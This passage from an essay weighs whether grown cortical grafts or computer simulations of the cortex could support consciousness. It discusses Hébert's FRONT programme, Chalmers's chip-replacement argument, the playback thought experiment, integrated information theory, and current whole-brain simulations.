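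Part of his evidence comes from people with slow-growing brain tumours. A stroke in an area needed for speech often leaves someone unable to speak properly, but a tumour that gradually invades the same area may cause few obvious problems, because other areas have time to take over. The French neurosurgeon Hugues Duffau maps speech in awake patients by stimulating the cortex with a small current before he removes tissue. In some patients he had to leave part of a tumour because the current there disrupted speech. When he operated again years later, speech no longer depended on that spot, and he could remove more.

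This is good evidence that the location of a function can change in an adult without the person losing it. It is weaker evidence for Hébert's plan, because the function usually moves to mature cortex near the tumour or in the opposite hemisphere, which has been connected to the rest of the brain for decades. A new graft would have no such history, and the brain might rely on other tissue instead. It could do this indefinitely for the first few grafts, but as less of the old cortex remained, the person would begin to lose abilities unless the grafts took them over.

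Experiments on animals address this gap more directly. In 2016 Falkner and colleagues killed some neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice and transplanted neurons from mouse embryos. Over several weeks the new neurons received connections from much the same areas as the old ones had, and came to respond to lines at particular angles. In 2023 Chen's team reported that some neurons in human organoids placed in the damaged visual cortex of adult rats also responded to what the rats saw. So new neurons can start to take part in vision in an adult brain. Neither experiment showed that a specific memory or skill had moved into the new neurons.

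The speed of human development would be a serious obstacle. Suppose surgeons replaced 5 per cent of the neocortex at a time and each graft took five years to become useful:

20 operations × 5 years = 100 years

Surgeons could replace several pieces at once, but that would give up some of the advantage of going slowly. They could also grow the tissue for longer in a dish, but giving it the right layers and connections would be harder there.

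In 2024 Hébert joined the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US agency that funds ambitious medical research, and set up a programme named Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue, or FRONT. It aims to develop grafts that restore abilities people have lost through strokes, injuries or degenerative disease, and to prepare the grafts for trials in patients. It doesn't aim to replace healthy cortex or extend life. Repair is an easier goal, because a graft that restored even part of a paralysed person's hand movement would be valuable, and most of the patient's original cortex would remain to work with it.

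### What a human graft could show

Achieving even FRONT's modest goal could produce better evidence for claim 2 than the mouse experiments have, because a person can describe a graft's effects. Suppose a stroke destroys part of someone's primary visual cortex, leaving them blind in part of their visual field. Surgeons fill the gap with grown tissue, and a few years later the person sees things in that part of the field. Researchers then briefly suppress the graft, and the restored sight disappears. The person's report would distinguish sight from blindsight, and the suppression would show that the graft's activity mattered. Together they would be strong evidence that manufactured cortex can perform the function that conscious vision requires of that area.

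If surgeons eventually replaced someone's entire neocortex and the person remembered their childhood, held conversations and reported seeing as before, it would be hard to deny that manufactured cortex can have the organisation a human mind needs. Philosophers often imagine replacing neurons with computer chips, which raises the extra question of whether anything other than living tissue can support experience. Hébert's grafts would avoid that question because they would be made of human neurons.

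But this would establish only part of claim 2. The grafts would have developed inside a living person, where the old cortex, the thalamus and years of ordinary experience shaped their connections. The sheet in the thought experiment would have to reach a similar organisation without an existing mind to copy. A successful replacement would show that manufactured tissue can have this organisation, and perhaps give engineers a pattern to aim for. It wouldn't show that the tissue could acquire it from artificial signals alone.

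We would learn even less from it about claim 1, because the new cortex would not be working alone. In *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened* (Starr, 2026), Pașca says his animals "are still mice", with a mouse's sense organs and subcortex. Hébert's patient would also keep their original thalamus, brainstem and body. Michel and Merker would both expect the patient to wake up and talk, but Michel would attribute the patient's experience to the new cortex, and Merker to the old midbrain with help from the cortex.

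To test claim 1, researchers would have to let a graft mature, cut its connections to the host while keeping its blood supply, and replace the host's arousal signals with artificial ones. The graft would then be in the same position as a child's isolated hemisphere, except that the artificial signals would keep it awake. The mouse would probably be able to behave much as apallial mice do, so researchers could learn nothing from its behaviour about whether the graft was having experiences of its own.

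## A cortex run on a computer

Hébert's grafts would replace a person's cortex with new living neurons. Claim 4, that a simulation does as well as the tissue, needs an argument that also covers replacements made of nonliving materials. In a well-known argument, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing neurons with silicon chips.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends organisational invariance, the principle that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough level of detail, has exactly the same kind of experience. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the system's input. What the parts are made of doesn't matter. He thinks neurons are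 probably a fine enough level for a brain.

He supports the principle by supposing that it is false and following the consequences:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with a chip for every neuron, has no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into such a copy gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that gives the same output as the neuron for every input, then replace a neighbouring neuron, and so on. The organisation stays the same throughout, and so does everything the person says and does.
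3. Experience must disappear somewhere along the way, either all at once or by fading.
4. If it disappears all at once, a single chip can remove a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.
5. If it fades, someone halfway through is conscious but wrong about nearly everything they experience. At a basketball game, they say that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, when they actually experience a faint pink and a murky brown.
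6. This person is rational and attentive, and their reasoning works as well as it ever did. It is very unlikely that such a person could be so badly mistaken, so the silicon copy probably does have experience.

The copy might still have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original person saw red. Chalmers imagines replacing the brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of the ten steps must change the experience by enough that a person would normally notice. Surgeons install a silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch changes the person's experience of an apple from red to blue or back. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers thinks this is even less believable than fading.

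The philosopher John Searle has suggested that the person might notice the change, realising with horror that they were going blind while their voice went on describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could correspond to this horror, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did. His reply seems right, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

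A better objection is that people can be badly wrong about their experience. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see. Chalmers answers that the damage has also impaired how these people form beliefs, whereas the person with chips has no such impairment. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't entirely remove the doubt, because our evidence that rational people usually judge their experiences correctly comes only from people whose brains consist of neurons.

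Chalmers predicts that if he underwent the experiment, he would report no change and become more convinced of his view. The chips guarantee that report whether or not his experience changes, so it would be no evidence for either side.

The argument also works best for a subject with beliefs about its own experience. A newly grown sheet of cortex might have no such beliefs, in which case it couldn't be wrong about its experience. To apply the principle to the sheet, we also have to assume that what holds for a rational adult holds for simpler minds, which is plausible.

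If surgeons replaced only someone's cortex with silicon and their experience stayed the same, Merker could still attribute the experience to the living midbrain, as he could with Hébert's grafts. The result would show that silicon can do the cortex's job in a living brain, but not that silicon can have experiences.

### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

The most common reply is that no chip could copy a neuron exactly. Pelczar distinguishes two ways biology might be essential. Ned Block holds that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond its role in the system. Rosa Cao argues that only biological material can play the required role. A neuron responds to many chemicals, changes its own shape, and exchanges substances with its neighbours and nearby blood vessels. A device that did all this might have to be another living cell.

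Chalmers replies that if silicon can't do what neurons do, then a silicon copy with the same organisation is impossible, so his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, makes the related point that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the necessary organisation. The principle covers only devices that have this organisation, so it could be true even if claim 4 is false, because claim 4 requires that a computer can have it.

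How serious this is depends on which of a neuron's activities matter for experience. If only the timing of its firing and the changes in its connections matter, a fairly simple device might be enough, but if the movement of individual molecules matters, even a very detailed simulation would leave something out. Chalmers's argument doesn't settle which is true, because he assumes that the copy is good enough.

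A network of a billion chips also differs from an ordinary computer, in which a few processors each do the work of many neurons in turn. Chalmers tries to connect the two cases by imagining tiny people in place of the chips. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written notes of each neuron's state, until one person does everything. He thinks the resulting system would still have experiences, though the person doing the work wouldn't share them. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the argument. Supporters of integrated information theory begin to disagree with him at this step.

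### Playing back a brain's activity

Chalmers changes the material and keeps the causal connections. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, keep the material and remove the connections. Their thought experiment tests the idea that the firing of neurons causes experience:

1. **Record.** A volunteer sees a green light and presses a button to report it. A machine records every impulse of every neuron in her brain.
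2. **Play back.** Electrodes force each neuron to repeat its recorded activity, overriding any signals from other neurons. Her motor neurons fire as before, so she presses the button.
3. **Disconnect.** Researchers block all the synapses in her brain. The electrodes still control every neuron, so the pattern of firing doesn't change.
4. **Cut.** Surgeons remove her visual cortex and keep it alive elsewhere, while its neurons go on firing on schedule. They then divide the brain again and again, until its neurons are scattered far apart.

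Researchers can already do the playback step on a small scale. In one experiment on a squid, a team recorded an impulse in a nerve cell and later forced the cell to repeat it. The next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original impulse.

If the volunteer experiences green during the playback because her neurons are firing in the right pattern, she should also experience it at every later step, since the pattern never changes. The experience would then end up belonging to a collection of scattered cells. If she doesn't experience green during the playback, the same firing in the same brain can occur with or without the experience, so firing alone isn't enough to produce it.

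Gidon and colleagues apply this dilemma to several theories:

| What experience depends on | When the volunteer would lose it |
|---|---|
| Certain neurons firing, feedback between cortical areas, or global broadcasting | Possibly never, unless the theory adds a further requirement |
| The brain's electromagnetic field | When surgeons move the tissue |
| How neurons affect one another, as in integrated information theory | As soon as the playback begins |

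The theories in the first row usually describe neurons influencing one another, so their supporters can say they meant real influence, not just the pattern of firing it produces. During the original experience, an impulse in one neuron helped to make another fire. During the playback, the machine makes every neuron fire and none of them responds to any other, so the second neuron would fire even if someone silenced the first.

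This reply is persuasive, but Gidon and colleagues ask why the brain should differ from other organs. If a machine made every muscle cell in a heart repeat its recorded activity, the heart would still pump blood, and a stomach treated the same way would still digest food. Pumping depends only on what the heart's muscles do. Calculating is different, because a calculator's display made to repeat the digits from an earlier sum shows the right answer without calculating anything. The dilemma therefore depends on whether having an experience is more like pumping or more like calculating.

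By contrast, Mitelut (2024) conjectures in *A theory of neural emulators* that conscious states depend on the sequence of neural activity and not on what causes it. As evidence, he cites operations in which a surgeon's electrode produces images, emotions or a desire to act. But the electrode only starts the activity, which then spreads through working connections. In the playback, no activity spreads from one neuron to another, so these operations don't strongly support the conjecture.

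Suppose the machine acts only if a neuron is about to depart from the recording and, by an enormous coincidence, none ever does. The neurons then affect one another just as they did originally, although the machine would have stopped them from doing anything else. It would be strange if an idle machine could take away her experience. This suggests that her experience depends on the influence neurons actually have on one another, not on what would have happened in other circumstances.

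Gidon and colleagues point out that if experience requires neurons to affect one another, a visual implant that dictated the firing of more and more neurons might eventually reduce what its user saw. The computer in the thought experiment should therefore send signals to the sheet and leave the neurons free to respond. A simulation should likewise calculate how its neurons affect one another rather than just display stored results.

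### Simulated rain

Most simulations avoid the playback problem because each simulated neuron's next state depends on the others. But Searle objected in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched. Gidon and colleagues quote his similar remark that a program simulating digestion can't digest a pizza. By the same reasoning, a program could simulate a brain without having experiences.

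*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers partly by strength. Some are objections only to the view that computation is what matters for consciousness, and leave open whether a computer could be conscious for another reason. According to others, the right computation would be very hard to carry out on a digital machine, and according to the strongest, digital consciousness is impossible. Searle's comparison with rain belongs to the first group if it means only that running a program isn't enough by itself.

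Searle's example of a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet, shows that a simulation doesn't automatically have the properties of the original. But some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player can beat a person. The example therefore doesn't show whether a simulation can have experience.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to say which simulations could be conscious. They accept that a film of a brain isn't conscious, nor is a file listing all its connections. They also accept that an observer could match the states of almost anything, even a rock, to the steps of a program without this giving the rock a mind. On their view, consciousness depends on computation that the system carries out through its own causes and effects, whether or not anyone interprets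 it.

They propose a demanding test of whether a simulation has the same computational structure as a brain. Imagine changing any relevant part of the brain, under any input, and recording how every other relevant part responds. The simulation has the same structure if a corresponding change to it always produces the corresponding responses. Their main result then takes one line:

experience = F(structure), so the same structure gives the same experience

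F stands for whatever law connects the two. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the result follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also give a version for imperfect copies:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in structure

Here L measures how sensitive experience is to small changes. If L is small, a slightly inaccurate simulation would have slightly different experiences, but if L is enormous, even tiny inaccuracies could change them a great deal. Nobody knows L, and there is no agreed way to measure either the inaccuracy or the change in experience, so engineers can't yet use the formula to work out how accurate a simulation must be.

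This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that calling something a simulation settles the question. But the result depends on assuming that experience is a function of this structure alone. Searle rejects that assumption, and Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they haven't shown it to be true.

### What integrated information theory counts

Integrated information theory gives a more precise reason for doubting claim 4. It attributes consciousness to the way a system's physical parts affect one another, measured by how much of that influence would be lost if the system were cut into pieces.

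A simplified example has two units, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). At every step, each unit copies the other. If A is on and B is off now, then A will be off and B on at the next step, with a probability of 1. Now cut the connection from A to B and let a coin toss determine B's next state. The probability of the same result falls to 1/2, so the information lost is:

log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit

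The theory looks for the cut that does the least damage. Here are three ways of connecting the units:

| Rule | Least damaging cut | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | Either connection | 1 bit |
| B copies A, and A follows an outside signal | From B to A | 0 bits |
| Each unit keeps its own state | Between the two units | 0 bits |

Only the first pair forms a single integrated system. Applying the full theory also requires working out what caused the present state and comparing many possible groups of units.

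Suppose a computer simulates the first pair, storing A and B in two memory cells. The processor copies A into a spare cell, copies B into A, and then copies the spare cell into B. The cells take on the right values, but neither acts directly on the other. Supporters of the theory say we should count the computer's physical components, which have the same wiring whether the machine is simulating a cortex or calculating a payroll. Kanai and Ma cite 2024 work by Graham Findlay and colleagues, who argue that a computer running a stored program can reproduce another system's function perfectly without reproducing its experience.

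The theory doesn't rule out all artificial brains. Chips that were physically connected like neurons might score well on its measure. The theory can therefore be consistent with the early steps of Chalmers's argument, and conflict only with a later one in which an ordinary processor takes over the work of many chips. According to the theory, a person's experience would shrink at that step while they continued to describe it as vivid. Supporters have to accept this, which is a real drawback. They also have to accept that a large enough grid of very simple components could be more conscious than a person, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014.

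Kanai and Ma ask why we should count transistors, when the parts that matter might be combinations of components, such as the groups that store A and B. Their example is nearly the same pair of units, with an extra input. If A starts on and B starts off, A's successive states are 1, 0, 1, 0. If someone switches B on at the start, they become 1, 1, 1, 1. A computer that updates two stored values responds the same way, so it has the right structure. A list that contains 1, 0, 1, 0 has no B to switch on. A long chain with separate components for each moment can also give the right output, but no single component in it is B throughout.

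Their account therefore excludes lists and chains but allows some ordinary computers. Pelczar's input-output functionalism is more permissive. He describes a living body controlled by an immense set of spreadsheets that list a movement for every possible pattern of sensory signals. Each entry also specifies which sheet to use next, so the body behaves exactly as it would with its original brain. On his view, this system has a mind.

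Pelczar supports his view with a version of Chalmers's switching argument, which creates a problem for Kanai and Ma. Suppose a switch connects a person's brain either to their own visual cortex or to a gigantic table that sends out the same signals. The person would notice no difference. If an unnoticed change in experience is impossible, the table must support experience as well as the visual cortex does. If the table lacks experience, such changes are possible and Chalmers's argument is much weaker. Kanai and Ma use his argument to support their view about chips, so they can't easily reject it for tables.

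Kanai and Ma also have no rule for choosing the right level of description. The same computer can be described as transistors, memory cells or simulated neurons, and its structure is different at each level. Under integrated information theory, only the level with the most integrated information counts. Kanai and Ma allow that one system might be conscious at several levels at once, and leave the choice open. Until somebody finds a convincing rule, two people could apply Kanai and Ma's test to the same simulated cortex and disagree about whether it matches the tissue.

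### Living material

Seth objects that no clear line divides what a brain does from what it is made of. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different machines, but there was no evolutionary pressure to separate a brain's activity from its material in this way. A neuron's firing changes its chemistry and structure, which affect how it fires next. Some neurons may even fire partly to deal with by-products of their own metabolism. If so, an exact replacement would need something like a metabolism, and even Chalmers's first chip would be much harder to build than it sounds.

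He connects this with his view that consciousness helps regulate the body, because that regulation extends down to the chemistry by which cells maintain themselves. A program doesn't have to maintain the computer it runs on.

Kanai and Ma reply that if metabolism matters, a simulation should reproduce it too. Whether this works depends on why metabolism matters. If it affects experience only by changing how neurons fire, a programmer can add equations for each cell's energy supply. The simulation will be slower, but it can still succeed. If experience depends on living cells actually keeping themselves in existence, adding a variable called "energy" won't be enough, because nothing happens to the computer when the variable reaches zero. Kanai and Ma accept that a simulation would fail in that case, but ask why self-maintenance should be necessary for experience.

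Seth's account doesn't fully answer that question, since people under deep anaesthesia maintain themselves without feeling anything. But he can also question whether organisation is sufficient, because every system we are confident is conscious also has living cells.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that only living things can be conscious. They treat experience as a fundamental part of reality and a living, self-maintaining body as the necessary sign of a conscious subject. Their argument depends partly on a broad definition of consciousness that includes simply undergoing life, even in dreamless sleep. By that definition, an isolated hemisphere full of slow waves might be conscious, and so might a grown sheet of cortex that never woke up. This leaves open whether either of them feels anything, or whether a simulation could.

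None of these objections refutes claim 4, but they make it depend more on philosophy than the other claims do. It is easier to defend for artificial neurons with real physical connections than for a program on an ordinary computer, because the physical version might be compatible with integrated information theory. Someone who is neutral between the theories should therefore be less confident about the simulated sheet than about a physical copy with the same connections.

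### How far simulation has got

Existing simulations are much too incomplete to test the claim. One of the most detailed is a model of a whole mouse cortex that Japanese and American researchers ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The program represents each neuron as a branching tree of several hundred compartments and calculates the voltage in each compartment.

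GeekWire reports that the computer needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, says that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time. Even at 32 times slower, simulating one year would take 32 years, which would be a serious obstacle to raising a simulated cortex from infancy.

Speed matters less for experience itself, at least to a functionalist, because the order and relative timing of events stay the same if every neuron slows down by the same amount. Campero and colleagues discuss some objections that tie experience to physical time, and on those views a slow simulation might not produce experience. Speed would also affect the choice of body. A virtual room can run as slowly as the cortex, but a robot in a real room would fall over before the cortex could respond.

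The model's omissions are more important. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it lacks plasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections, so it can't learn. It also lacks very detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A video in the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* shows the simulated cortex at rest. Arkhipov emphasises that running such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

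The individual neurons are simplified too. According to Neulite, the simulation program's website, they follow a "perisomatic" model. In such models, the channels that produce impulses are only near the cell body, and the branches carry signals passively. But according to the theory that Aru and Larkum helped to develop, consciousness depends on active processes in the upper branches of certain neurons. If the theory is right, the simulation leaves out the processes needed for consciousness, even though it has hundreds of compartments per cell.

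Other projects simulate far more neurons in less detail. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) projects that a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Futurism reported this projection as something the team had already shown. The largest actual runs used 1,024 graphics processors with 225,000 neurons on each, or about 230 million neurons. That network had random connections, so it resembled the cortex in its statistics but not in its layers or areas. The team also simulated small patches of 32 visual areas of macaque cortex, at about 15 times slower than real time.

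Researchers have since simulated networks the size of a whole human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using more than 11 million processor cores. They based the wiring on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), including a type that follows bundles of fibres. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and these scans can't show which of them connect to which, so the program fills in the individual connections by rule. To save memory, it recalculates synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all, but it would have to store the new strength of any synapse that changed through learning.

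*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a much smaller model of a fruit fly's brain, whose wiring comes from a map of the connections between the neurons of an actual fly. Comparing it with the others shows how knowledge of the wiring declines as the models get larger:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Where the wiring comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain | About 100,000 | 50 million | A map of individual connections |
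| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Databases of cell types and connections between regions |
| Largest network run by Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Random connections |
| Human brain on LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Brain scans, with individual connections filled in by rule |

The human-sized model has roughly the right number of neurons and roughly the right large-scale connections, but it lacks the much finer details that a person's memories and skills depend on, so it isn't a copy of anybody's brain. A cortex built from such a generic design would also have to meet claim 2. If it showed no sign of a mind, the missing details would explain this at least as well as any of the philosophical objections.

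*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* also describes BAAIWorm, which is closer in design to the sheet with its virtual room. BAAIWorm connects a detailed model of part of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated body in simulated surroundings, and the simulated worm's movements affect what it senses next. But a real roundworm of this kind has only 302 neurons in total and nothing like a cortex.

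### Why the cortex needs company in software too

An accurate simulation of isolated cortex should fall into slow waves like those in the disconnected hemispheres of children if it receives no arousal signals. The waves would suggest that the simulation was accurate, but supporting a mind would require adding what was missing. The mouse model, for example, lacks the neuromodulators that help keep a living cortex awake.

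The programmer would then need to simulate the thalamus, the basal ganglia and perhaps a brainstem and a body, just as someone working with living tissue would have to replace them. Kanai and Ma's test likewise implies that a simulation has to include the body and its surroundings if the organisation that matters extends into them.

Adding the rest of the brain might not require much more computing power. The roughly 700 million neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum are few compared with the cortex's 16 billion:

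700 million ÷ 16 billion ≈ 4 per cent

This understates the work, because the brainstem contains many small groups of cells with different chemistry and connections. Still, someone who can simulate the whole cortex has little reason to stop there. Connecting living cortex to a living brainstem in the laboratory is a different kind of task from growing the cortex, but on a computer both tasks mean adding more equations. Arkhipov's long-term goal is to simulate the entire brain, and a mind simulated that way wouldn't depend on claim 1.

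A cortex simulated by itself could help test claim 1, even if no simulation is ever conscious. Researchers could send it steady pulses in place of the missing arousal signals and see whether the slow waves stopped. They could then add a simple artificial thalamus, measure whether the cortex's responses became more complex, and remove it again. They could repeat this thousands of times with different wiring, which would be impossible with a child's hemisphere. If the model were accurate, the results would show only what kind of activity an isolated cortex can sustain, but researchers could use them to choose which signals to try first on living tissue.

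If claim 4 is false, such experiments can't hurt the simulated cortex. If the claim is true, an accurate enough model that researchers managed to wake might be able to suffer, and they could copy it, restart it or run it for years without noticing that it was suffering.
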